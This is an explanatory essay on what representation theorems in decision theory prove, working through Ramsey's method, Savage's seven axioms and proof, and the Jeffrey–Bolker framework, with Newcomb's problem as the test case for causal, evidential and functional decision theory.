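# What representation theorems in decision theory establish, and how they are misapplied in the dispute between causal, evidential and functional decision theory

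## What is a representation theorem, and which decision theories is it used to judge?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they should choose, when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. Its central rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A representation theorem is a mathematical result that connects this rule to an agent's preferences, which contain no numbers. If the preferences obey certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities for which ranking the options by expected utility exactly matches the agent's own ranking.

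The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the earliest such theorem in 1926, and many others have followed. According to *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011), philosophers have tried to use these theorems to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are, and to justify the requirement that a rational agent maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think the theorems can do neither. Rival versions of the expected utility rule disagree in certain peculiar cases, and people on several sides have also cited a representation theorem, or an opponent's lack of one, as a reason to prefer their own version.

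### From numbers to a ranking, and back again

The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* has a small example that introduces most of the vocabulary. You are deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Taking it and leaving it are the acts. Rain and dry weather are the states, a state being a way the world may be that settles what each act leads to. Each act in each state produces an outcome, and a utility is a number for how much you value that outcome: 0 for having the umbrella in the rain, −1 for lugging it about on a dry day, −10 for getting wet, 0 for a dry day with free hands. Finally there is your credence in each state, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Say your credence in rain is 0.3. Then

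take: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7
leave: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3

and you should take the umbrella, even though you think it will probably stay dry. With these utilities, taking it comes out ahead whenever your credence in rain is above 1 in 11.

Here one starts with credences and utilities and derives a preference ranking (an ordering of the options from worse to better) from them. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* calls this the naive way of doing decision theory. The standard way starts with rational preference and uses a representation theorem to construct the probabilities and utilities from it.

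In its general form the theorem has two parts. Write f ≿ g for "the agent ranks act f at least as high as act g", and f(s) for the outcome of f in state s. The existence part is this: if ≿ obeys the axioms, there is a probability function P over states and a utility function u over outcomes such that

f ≿ g exactly when EU(f) ≥ EU(g), where EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summing over the states s.

The other part, the uniqueness clause, states how far the ranking determines P and u. In the theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage (1954), the usual model for the rest, P is unique and u is unique up to a choice of unit and zero point. If u works, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales as the stock examples of such a scale. It makes no sense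 to ask whether 20 degrees is really twice as hot as 10, but ratios between temperature differences are the same on both scales.

Elliott (2017) notes in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction* that a uniqueness result holds only relative to a chosen decision rule and to assumptions about the functions that go into it. For example, suppose we replace the probability of every state by its square, and change the rule so that the agent takes the square root of each weight before multiplying by the utility. Every act gets the same score as before, so this description fits the ranking exactly as well as the ordinary one. The uniqueness clause excludes a second probability function that would represent the same ranking under the expected utility rule, but it leaves open a different rule with different inputs.

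### What a bare ranking gives you

The simplest representation theorem involves no uncertainty. Suppose a traveller can get to work by train, by bus or on foot, and prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking. Suppose also that the ranking is complete, meaning the traveller can compare any two options (ties allowed), and transitive, which here means the traveller also prefers the train to walking. We can then represent the ranking with numbers by giving each option one point for every option it is at least as good as, including itself. The train gets 3, the bus 2 and walking 1.

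These numbers represent only the order of the traveller's preferences. Bradley's (2014) survey *Decision Theory* states the general result that a utility function can always represent a complete and transitive ranking of a countable set, and that any order-preserving transformation of that function represents the ranking equally well. We could therefore replace 3, 2, 1 with 100, 2, 1 or with 3, 2.9, −50. The ranking doesn't determine whether the traveller likes the train a little more than the bus or vastly more, and assigning 100 to the train doesn't settle this either.

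Both conditions are needed. If the traveller preferred the train to the bus and the bus to walking, but also walking to the train, the train's number would have to be larger than itself. If the traveller had no view about how the bus compares with walking, any two numbers would imply one. Bradley describes a way to represent incomplete rankings with a set of utility functions, where one option counts as at least as good as another only when every function in the set agrees. With uncountably many options, even a complete, transitive ranking may have no utility function. The classic example is an agent who cares about safety first and uses speed only to break ties, where both can vary continuously. To rule out such cases, the theorist has to add some form of continuity condition, which suggests that not every axiom in these theorems is included because rationality requires it.

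### Lotteries, and then Ramsey

A ranking gives more than an order only if the things ranked have more structure. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities. They added two axioms to completeness and transitivity. The independence axiom requires that if two lotteries are equally good, mixing each in the same proportion with a third lottery leaves the mixtures equally good. The Archimedean axiom requires that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed by other things if its probability is small enough. If an agent's ranking satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and u is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

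Suppose we assign utility 1 to the train and 0 to walking, and the traveller is indifferent between the bus for certain and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the train and otherwise a walk. Then the bus has utility 0.8. A different scale could assign 15 to the train, 13 to the bus and 5 to walking, but on either scale the gap between train and bus is a fifth of the gap between train and walking. The assignment 100, 2, 1, which was harmless before, is now wrong because it would make the bus exactly as good as a lottery with a 1 in 99 chance of the train.

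It is not obvious that this measures how much the traveller likes the bus. Bradley reports that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen objected that such numbers mix the value of an outcome with the agent's attitude to taking risks. Someone who prefers £50 for certain to an even chance of £100 may get less out of the second £50 than the first, or may dislike gambling, and the utility function looks the same either way. Bradley accepts the conceptual point, but thinks nobody has yet fully managed to separate the two.

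Most decisions, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, don't come with given probabilities. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home may be confident that the day will be dry, or may not mind getting wet. The choice depends on both belief and desire, so a theorist who observes only choices has to separate the two. Ramsey had already found a way to do this in 1926. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs his method in four steps.

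Start with a proposition whose truth makes no difference to how the agent values anything else. Ramsey calls such a proposition ethically neutral. For a traveller with no interest in football, P might be "yesterday's match was a draw". Now consider two conditional prospects: "train if P, walk if not", and "walk if P, train if not". If the traveller is indifferent between them while preferring the train to walking, then, writing c for the credence in P,

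c · u(train) + (1 − c) · u(walk) = c · u(walk) + (1 − c) · u(train).

This rearranges to (2c − 1) · (u(train) − u(walk)) = 0, and since the two utilities differ, c must be one half. So we can infer a credence from indifference alone, without being given any probabilities.

Next, Ramsey uses this fifty-fifty proposition to compare differences in value. If P has credence one half, then ranking "A if P, D if not" above "B if P, C if not" means that u(A) + u(D) is greater than u(B) + u(C), or in other words that the step from B up to A is bigger than the step from D up to C. With comparisons of this sort one can find the prospect that lies midway between two others, then the midpoints of the halves, and so on, until there is a ruler fine enough to measure everything the agent cares about. The last step gets the remaining credences from the ruler. Find a prospect Z that the agent ranks level with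 "X if Q, Y if not". Then

credence in Q = (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y)).

If Q is some other proposition whose truth doesn't in itself matter to our traveller, and they find the bus exactly as good as "train if Q, walk if not", then their credence in Q is (0.8 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.8.

At every step, Ramsey's method assumes that the agent values a conditional prospect by its expected utility. Bradley argues that this is not a flaw given Ramsey's aim, which was to measure belief by assuming a theory of action, not to prove that theory correct. Ramsey thought the theory was only "a useful approximation to the truth". Much of the later confusion comes from expecting one theorem both to measure credences and to justify a decision rule. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and proposes a new one that does not need ethically neutral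 propositions.

Savage later gave the first rigorous derivation of probabilities and utilities together, starting from preferences among acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theorem that starts from preferences among propositions of any kind.

### Two sorts of axiom

Transitivity seems to be a different kind of condition from the continuity condition we needed a moment ago, because violating it looks like a fault in the person. Someone with cyclical preferences can be led round the cycle, paying a little at each swap for something they like better, and end up where they started with less money. An agent whose preferences don't extend to arbitrarily small chances, by contrast, has done nothing wrong.

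Decision theorists distinguish rationality axioms, which they defend as demands of reason, from structural axioms, which make the ranking rich enough for the proof to work. The distinction comes from the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Bradley (2014) reports Suppes's tests for a structural axiom, which are that it requires certain things to exist and that it does not follow from the agent's having an expected utility representation.

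The proof of a representation theorem needs structural axioms because people's actual preferences don't determine exact credences. Suppose we know only that you would rather win a prize if it stays dry than if it rains. We can conclude that your credence in rain is below one half, but nothing more precise. Now suppose there is also a raffle with 100 tickets that you regard as equally likely to win. If you would rather have the prize depend on rain than on 29 of the tickets, but would rather have it depend on 31 tickets than on rain, your credence in rain is between 0.29 and 0.31. A larger raffle can narrow the range further, but getting a single exact number requires preferences over finer and finer raffles without end, which nobody actually has.

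Whether completeness is a structural axiom is contested. It follows from having an expected utility representation, since any two numbers are comparable, so Suppes's tests do not make it structural. But the philosopher James Joyce counts it as structural, and Bradley agrees that rationality does not require it. We often have no view about how two things compare, and when decisive information is on its way it may be a mistake to form one. The best defence Bradley can find supports only the weaker requirement that a sensible person's preferences be *extendible* to a complete ranking without contradiction. This matters for any argument of the form "a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, therefore...", because a perfectly rational agent may not satisfy some of the axioms.

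### The three rules

So far "expected utility" has meant one thing. But there is more than one way to fill in the probabilities, and the differences between the three decision theories in dispute all lie there. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put all three into a common form. Each assigns to an act a the value

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · u(o), summing over the outcomes o,

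where P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario in which the agent does a. The theories differ over how to build the scenario.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. It uses ordinary conditional probability:

EDT: Σ P(o | a) · u(o).

Jeffrey calls this quantity the desirability of a; "news value" is the more transparent name. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose expected effects are best. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which Yudkowsky and Soares adopt,

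CDT: Σ P(o | do(a)) · u(o).

Evaluating do(a) means taking a causal model of the situation, setting the act to a, and recalculating everything downstream of the act while leaving everything else unchanged. The philosopher David Lewis had earlier achieved a similar effect by defining each state as a complete hypothesis about how outcomes depend causally on acts. The agent weights these hypotheses by unconditional credence.

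Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between the two kinds of probability with a choice between picking up a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If you learned that a sensible person took the $1, you might well infer that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. The conditional probability takes this inference into account. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100 with everything else unchanged, she would have been poorer.

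Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. The agent chooses as if selecting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed or modelled, whether in its own head or in somebody else's. The formula is like CDT's except for the thing that gets set:

FDT: Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(o).

Here G is a map of what depends on what, including what depends on the results of computations, and FDT(P, G) is the output of the agent's own procedure given its credences P and that map. But a function's output is logically necessary, so supposing that it is different is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call this a counterpossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general account of how to reason with such suppositions or how to draw up G, so they take the map as given.

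In most of life it makes no difference which of the three sums you use, because they are equal when the only things correlated with your act are its effects. They differ when something is correlated with the act without being caused by it, as in a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

Two boxes are in front of you. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. We treat dollars as utilities.

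EDT uses the probability that the opaque box is full given each act. Taking one box is strong evidence that it is full, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000. (The paper prints $999,000 here by mistake; it gives $990,000 for the same sum under FDT.) Taking both is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box, provided that the agent isn't already certain of what it will do, because probabilities conditional on an act of probability zero are undefined.

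In CDT, your act does not affect the contents of the opaque box, so your credence p that the box is full is the same in both sums. Taking both boxes therefore has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking only the opaque box, whatever p is.

FDT treats the predictor's model of you as one of the places where your decision function is evaluated. Setting the function's output therefore changes both the prediction and the act, and FDT's figures are the same as EDT's.

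| Rule | One box | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 990,000 | 11,000 | one box |
| CDT | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | both boxes |
| FDT | 990,000 | 11,000 | one box |

EDT and FDT agree on this problem, but they don't always agree. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion in an artery causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An agent following the simplest version of EDT abstains, because smoking is evidence of cancer (defenders of EDT have more elaborate versions on which the agent doesn't abstain). An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, contains no model of anyone's decision function. A CDT agent also smokes.

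The two sides have long argued over which rule is right. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who predictably take one box end up rich. The standard reply from causal decision theorists, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Joyce, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that people shouldn't be blamed for being put in a situation that punishes the sensible disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what people will do, and that anyone is free to take one box.

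A representation theorem can look like a useful test of the three rules because it doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about Newcomb problems. It derives a formula containing probabilities from premises about preferences, and the rules disagree about which probabilities to use. Savage's formula weights outcomes by the unconditional probabilities of states, much as Lewis's version of CDT does, while Jeffrey's uses conditional probabilities, as EDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT "borrows" a 1999 theorem of Joyce's, which Joyce designed to cover both causal and evidential theories. These connections raise the question of whether a theorem about preferences can decide between the three rules, or whether the choice has to be made before the theorem is applied.

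## What does Savage's theorem prove?

Ramsey assumed that people value conditional prospects by expected utility, and used the assumption to measure their credences. Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; revised 1972), does not assume this. He imposes seven axioms on an agent's ranking of acts and proves that anyone who satisfies them ranks acts as if by expected utility. He offered the axioms mainly as a standard of consistency for his own decisions, much like the rules of logic. He thought them "crude and shallow" as a psychological theory.

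### Acts as functions

Savage's example is making an omelette. You have five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. You can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
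| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

The columns of the table are states, and a set of states is an event. An act is a row, which represents a function that assigns an outcome to each state. If two acts have the same outcome in every state, Savage counts them as one act.

This scheme can also represent more complicated problems. If you aren't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, you can use four states instead of two. If one decision would lead to another, you can treat the sequence as a single choice between plans, such as "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong have toast". But no two states can differ over logic or mathematics. Savage's idealised person is never uncertain about anything that reasoning alone could settle, such as the digits of π.

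Savage's agent has to rank not only the three acts on offer but every possible assignment of the table's six different outcomes to the two states, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 acts. One of them yields no omelette if the egg is good and a six-egg omelette if it is rotten. The philosopher John Broome calls the requirement that the ranking cover every function from states to outcomes the rectangular field assumption. Savage builds it into his definitions, but Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, lists it as an axiom, P0, because the theorem depends on it so much.

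### The seven axioms

P1 requires the ranking of acts to be complete and transitive. Savage considered letting some acts be incomparable, which would fit the feeling of being unable to decide. He guessed that this approach would be unproductive, but admitted that only enthusiastic exploration could show whether he was right.

He introduces the idea behind P2 with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win, so he buys. Savage calls this the sure-thing principle. In this form it is too loose to use in a proof, because it refers to what the businessman would do if he *knew* something, and the framework contains only states, outcomes and acts. P2 expresses the idea in those terms. Consider four acts whose outcomes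 depend on tomorrow's weather:

| Act | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| f | a book | £10 |
| g | a scarf | £10 |
| f′ | a book | nothing |
| g′ | a scarf | nothing |

If it stays dry, f and g yield the same thing, so the only reason to prefer one to the other is what they yield in the rain. The same is true of f′ and g′, and in the rain f′ yields the same as f, and g′ the same as g. P2 requires your ranking of two acts not to depend on states in which they yield the same thing, so if you prefer f to g, it requires you to prefer f′ to g′.

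P2 also lets Savage define preference between acts *given* an event. You prefer f to g given rain if you prefer f to g after both are changed to yield the same outcome in dry weather. P2 guarantees that your preference doesn't depend on which outcome that is.

We can now prove that the businessman was right. Suppose he prefers buying to not buying given either result. Let h be an act that has the outcome of not buying if the Republican wins and the outcome of buying if the Democrat wins. Buying and h differ only if the Republican wins, so he prefers buying to h. Likewise, h and not buying differ only if the Democrat wins, so he prefers h to not buying. By transitivity, he prefers buying to not buying. He may have no way of performing h, so even this short proof relies on the rectangular field assumption.

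Bradley points out that P2 is compelling only because of how Savage defines acts. In ordinary life, two acts can have the same possible outcomes while one makes the better outcome more likely, and then we should prefer that one. If buying the property would swing the election, the businessman couldn't decide just by considering each result in turn. Savage's framework excludes such effects. Many people also violate P2 in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which matters if we want to defend the axiom as a requirement of rationality.

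P3 requires your preferences between outcomes to stay the same given any event, except for "null" events, which you treat as virtually impossible. Savage defines these preferences using constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. You prefer one outcome to another if you prefer the constant act that yields it. Suppose you are choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket for a picnic with friends. You prefer the bathing suit, but you would prefer the racket if you knew that the picnic would be nowhere near water. This would violate P3 if owning a bathing suit were an outcome, but Savage replies that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while everyone else swims. P3 therefore also requires us to describe outcomes specifically enough that learning the state never changes which of them you prefer.

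P4 lets us infer beliefs from bets. Savage imagines a person holding a brown egg and a white egg. We offer them a dollar if the egg they pick turns out to be good, and we promise to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens. If they bet on the brown egg, we conclude that they think it more likely to be good. The exchange removes any interest they have in the eggs themselves, much as Ramsey wanted propositions whose truth did not matter to the agent. P4 requires that the choice of egg not depend on the size of the prize. Savage noticed that people might not bother to think carefully about a penny, so he pretended that thinking takes no effort.

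P5 requires that the agent prefer at least one outcome to another. Otherwise there would be no prize to bet with.

P6 requires that there be events too small to change your preference. Suppose you prefer f to g, and take any outcome x, however good or bad. Then you must be able to divide the states into finitely many events such that, if the outcome of f or of g is changed to x throughout any one of them, you still prefer f to g.

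P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. It requires you to rank f at least as high as g if you prefer f to every possible outcome of g, or if you prefer every possible outcome of f to g. The axiom also applies to preferences given an event.

Bradley reports that only P5 and P6 are structural by Suppes's tests. An expected utility maximiser who is indifferent between all outcomes violates P5, and one who has preferences but lives in a world with just two states violates P6. P7 is not structural, since an expected utility can't be higher than all the utilities it averages. Joyce's list of structural axioms also includes completeness and the rectangular field assumption. Bradley himself counts only transitivity and P2 as unambiguous principles of rational preference. He regards P3 as a restriction on how we specify outcomes and states, and P4 as a link between preference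 and belief that nobody would accept without already having a view about how the two are related.

P6 is harder to classify than this suggests. Bradley thinks it raises no pressing philosophical issue, and that seems right about its demand for small events. But like von Neumann and Morgenstern's Archimedean axiom, P6 also rules out outcomes so bad that no benefit could outweigh even the smallest chance of them. *A Savage-like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (Molnar 2017) describes someone who accepts all the other axioms but is unwilling to bet their life against a penny at any odds. Calling P6 structural doesn't settle whether that person is irrational, which is a question about what reason requires.

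### From bets to probabilities

Savage defines "more likely" in terms of bets. A bet on an event yields the better of two outcomes if the event happens and the worse one if it doesn't. E is more likely than F, for you, if you would rather bet on E than on F with the same two outcomes. P4 guarantees that your preference doesn't depend on which two outcomes we use.

This relation has the properties that we expect of "more likely than". For example, if E is more likely than F, and D can't happen together with either, then "E or D" should be more likely than "F or D". This holds because the bets on E and F both yield the worse outcome if D happens. If we change both bets to yield the better outcome in that case, they become the bets on "E or D" and "F or D". We have changed only what the two bets had in common, so by P2 your preference between them stays the same.

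These properties aren't enough to give us numerical probabilities. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) mentions a known counterexample with only five states, in which a ranking of events has all of them but no probability function matches it. To get numbers, we need something like the raffle tickets we used earlier to narrow down your credence in rain.

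Suppose you consider a coin fair. Three tosses can produce eight sequences of heads and tails, and you don't mind which one you bet on. Let E be the event that it rains tomorrow. You would rather bet on E than on any three of the sequences together, but you would not rather bet on E than on four of them. A probability function that matches your bets must give each sequence a probability of 1/8, so P(E) is more than 3/8 = 0.375 and at most 4/8 = 0.5.

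As with the raffle, a finer division narrows the range. Ten tosses give 1,024 sequences and a range about 0.001 wide. If we keep adding tosses, only one number lies in all of the ranges.

Savage can't assume that there is a coin you consider fair. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had proposed an axiom that we can divide the states into any number of equally likely events. Savage preferred P6, which he acknowledged was logically stronger but found easier to accept. Applied to bets, P6 implies that if E is more likely than F, we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that F together with it is still less likely than E. The possible outcomes of a long enough series of coin tosses provide such a division, even if the coin is biased.

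The proof then has to construct equally likely events out of small ones. Gaifman and Liu describe how Savage does this. He divides an event into two parts, C and D, and a remainder, G, such that C together with G is at least as likely as D, and D together with G is at least as likely as C. He then moves some of G into C and some into D, keeping this balance. The part he moves is at least as likely as the part he leaves behind. As he repeats this, the remainder becomes less likely than any event that you don't regard as virtually impossible. After infinitely many rounds, he has split the original event into two equally likely halves, and splitting the halves in the same way gives quarters, eighths and so on.

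We can calculate P(E) without exactly equal pieces, as long as no r pieces together are ever more likely than any r + 1 pieces. Suppose there are n such pieces, and let k be the largest number of them that we can combine into an event no more likely than E. Savage shows that P(E) must then lie between (k − 1)/n and (k + 2)/n. These limits differ by 3/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. P(E) is therefore the limit of k/n, and no other probability function can match the agent's bets.

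### From probabilities to utilities

Once he has the probabilities, Savage can treat acts as lotteries of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern studied. The probability that an act yields a given outcome is the probability of the set of states in which it does so. As Bradley explains, the main task is to show that the ranking of acts with finitely many outcomes corresponds to a ranking of lotteries that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their theorem then supplies the utilities.

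In the omelette problem, suppose that your ranking of bets gives utility 1 to a six-egg omelette, 0.8 to a five-egg omelette and 0 to having no omelette, in the same way that the traveller's ranking of lotteries fixed the utility of the bus. Suppose also that washing a saucer lowers the utility of either omelette by 0.05, and that you don't mind wasting one egg. If p is your credence that the sixth egg is good, then

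bowl: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
saucer: p × 0.95 + (1 − p) × 0.75 = 0.75 + 0.2p
throw away: 0.8

You should throw the egg away if p is below 0.25, break it straight into the bowl if p is above 0.9375, and use the saucer if p is in between.

Savage needs P7 for acts with infinitely many outcomes. These acts also explain why the utilities in his theorem have to be bounded. If utilities had no upper limit, some act would yield an outcome worth at least 2 with probability 1/2, at least 4 with probability 1/4, at least 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility would be infinite, and the agent would still have to rank it, because the agent ranks every function from states to outcomes. By P2 and P3, the agent must prefer a version of the act with a better outcome in the first case, but that version also has infinite expected utility, so expected utility can't represent the preference.

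### The theorem

We can now state the result. Molnar gives it in the form that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published in 1970. If an agent's ranking of all functions from states to outcomes satisfies P1 to P7, then:

1. There is exactly one probability function P such that, for all events E and F, the agent considers E more likely than F exactly when P(E) > P(F).
2. For every event A and every number r between 0 and 1, there is an event B within A such that P(B) = r · P(A).
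3. There is a bounded utility function u such that f ≿ g exactly when ∫ u(f(s)) dP(s) ≥ ∫ u(g(s)) dP(s), and u is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

The integral is the expected utility of an act. It replaces the sum that we used earlier because there are infinitely many states.

P is finitely additive, which means that if no two of a finite number of events can both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. This need not be true for infinitely many events. For instance, finite additivity allows a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero but one of them is certain to win. Savage thought that rationality did not require additivity for infinitely many events.

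The second clause implies that P has no atoms. An atom is an event with positive probability that we can't divide into less probable parts. The table for the omelette problem has only two columns, so it can't satisfy this condition, and strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to it. Gaifman and Liu observe that when there are finitely many events, preferences limit the possible probabilities and utilities but generally don't determine them. To apply the theorem, we would have to divide "the egg is good" into finer states, for instance by the results of an endless series of coin tosses. The agent would then have to rank every function from these finer states to outcomes.

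Savage didn't require probabilities to add up over infinitely many events, but when he cuts events in half in his proof, he combines infinitely many pieces and assumes that the result is itself an event. He admitted that this might seem peculiar, but saw no way to avoid it. Gaifman and Liu avoid it by stopping after finitely many rounds and keeping track of many small remainders at once. They still get a unique P, but the second clause becomes slightly weaker. Any event contains events whose share of its probability is as close as we like to r, but perhaps none whose share is exactly r.

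### Acts that nobody could perform

The proof also needs an assumption that Savage never lists among his axioms, that for every outcome there is a constant act that yields it in every state. The rectangular field assumption guarantees this, since a constant function is still a function. But in the omelette problem, the constant act for the outcome "good six-egg omelette" must produce one even from five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu remark that you can no doubt imagine such a miracle, but the theory requires you to rank it alongside the acts you can actually perform. They also give the example of a traveller who plans to fly to a nearby city. "Arrived by plane at noon" is a possible outcome if the flight leaves as usual, but not if the airline cancels it.

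Acts that aren't constant can be just as strange. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on an online forum, gives the example of making a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some people, apparently including Joyce, consider nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that such acts are like "construction lines in geometry", and that you can say whether an act would be attractive even if it isn't available. The comparison is not very convincing, because a triangle already determines where a construction line goes, but your preferences among possible acts don't determine how you would rank impossible ones. Savage therefore has to ask you for further preferences, and his utilities depend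 on them.

Bradley adds that P3 makes the difficulty worse, because satisfying it requires more precise descriptions of outcomes, and these fit fewer states. You may prefer £100 to a case of wine, but not if inflation is high, so we have to describe the outcome differently, perhaps as "£100 when inflation is low". But the rectangular field assumption then requires you to rank an act that yields "£100 when inflation is low" in states where inflation is high.

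Gaifman and Liu show that we can avoid much of this by assuming only two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other. For example, whatever the condition of the egg, one act could give you a dollar and the other nothing. Two such acts are enough to obtain the probabilities, because a bet has only two possible outcomes. Other outcomes need only be feasible, meaning that some act yields them in an event that the agent doesn't regard as virtually impossible. Gaifman and Liu then use P1 to P6 to derive utilities for all feasible outcomes, and prove that the agent ranks all acts with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. They leave open whether the result extends to acts with infinitely many outcomes, and argue that a theory of human decisions doesn't need such acts.

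This seems a good trade-off, but it doesn't remove every act the agent couldn't perform. Gaifman and Liu still assume that for any two acts and any event, there is an act that matches the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't. One such act breaks the egg into the bowl if it is good and throws it away if it is rotten, which you could do only if you already knew the egg's condition. Still, each outcome of this act occurs in a state where it is possible, so the agent doesn't have to rank an act that pairs a state with an outcome impossible in that state.

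### Small worlds

In principle, a state could describe the entire history of the universe, and an act could be a plan for the rest of your life. Savage calls choosing among such plans the "look before you leap" principle. He thinks it is the right ideal for the theory but ridiculous to follow all the way, since we couldn't plan even a picnic like that. In practice, we apply the theory to small worlds, which ignore most of the distinctions between states. For example, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of a world that contains one egg. In a world with a dozen eggs, it corresponds to 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven.

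Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might always be a matter of judgement and experience. The choice affects whether an agent satisfies the axioms. In a small world where the outcomes are "has a bathing suit" and "has a tennis racket", the person going on the picnic violates P3. If the states also include where the picnic is, and the outcomes include how the afternoon goes, the same person satisfies P3. So an apparent violation may be due to a poor description of the problem rather than a fault in the person.

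### Probabilities for states alone

P applies only to sets of states. An act is a function, so the theorem gives no probability to your breaking the egg into the bowl. It gives the probability that you would have a six-egg omelette for breakfast if you performed a particular act, but not the probability that you will have one, because that also depends on which act you are going to perform. Elliott points out that this is true of every theorem that builds acts out of states and outcomes and starts from preferences alone, even if it allows states to depend on acts. Some philosophers welcome this because they believe you can't have credences about what you will do while you are deciding what to do, but Elliott thinks you can.

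Bradley objects that people have beliefs about many things that depend on their own acts, and Savage's theorem doesn't measure these beliefs or show that they ought to obey the laws of probability. Savage's formula for expected utility gives each state the same probability whichever act we are evaluating, so we must choose states that don't depend on the acts. In Newcomb's problem, the two sides disagree about what kind of dependence matters.

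## What does the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem prove?

Savage's theorem requires states that don't depend on what you do, and it assigns no probabilities to your own acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey proposed a theory with neither feature. He treated acts, states and outcomes as propositions, which the agent ranks in a single order. Bolker proved the representation theorem for rankings of this kind.

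### One ranking for acts, states and outcomes

A proposition is anything that can be true or false, such as "it rains on Saturday", "I take an umbrella" or "I get wet". We can think of it as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. An act is a proposition that you believe you can make true at will. You rank one proposition above another if you would rather learn that the first is true, so the ranking orders propositions by their news value, which Jeffrey calls desirability.

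If A and B can't both be true, then

des(A or B) = (P(A) · des(A) + P(B) · des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

This is an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each proposition is if one of them is true. The same formula works for longer lists. Suppose you might spend Saturday at the beach, and the day could go in three ways:

| Day at the beach | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
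| Warm and sunny | 0.2 | 10 |
| Cold and sunny | 0.2 | 4 |
| Rainy | 0.1 | −6 |

The desirability of a day at the beach is (0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6)) / 0.5 = 4.4. The other half of the probability belongs to days spent elsewhere, which don't enter the sum.

We could also have divided the possibilities into just "sunny" and "rainy". A sunny day at the beach has desirability (2 + 0.8) / 0.4 = 7, and (0.4 × 7 + 0.1 × (−6)) / 0.5 is again 4.4. The result never depends on how we divide the possibilities. If U is a proposition's desirability multiplied by its probability P, then its desirability is U / P. For incompatible propositions, U adds up in the same way as probability, so U(A or B) = U(A) + U(B). If we divide a proposition differently, we add up different pieces but get the same total U and the same total P.

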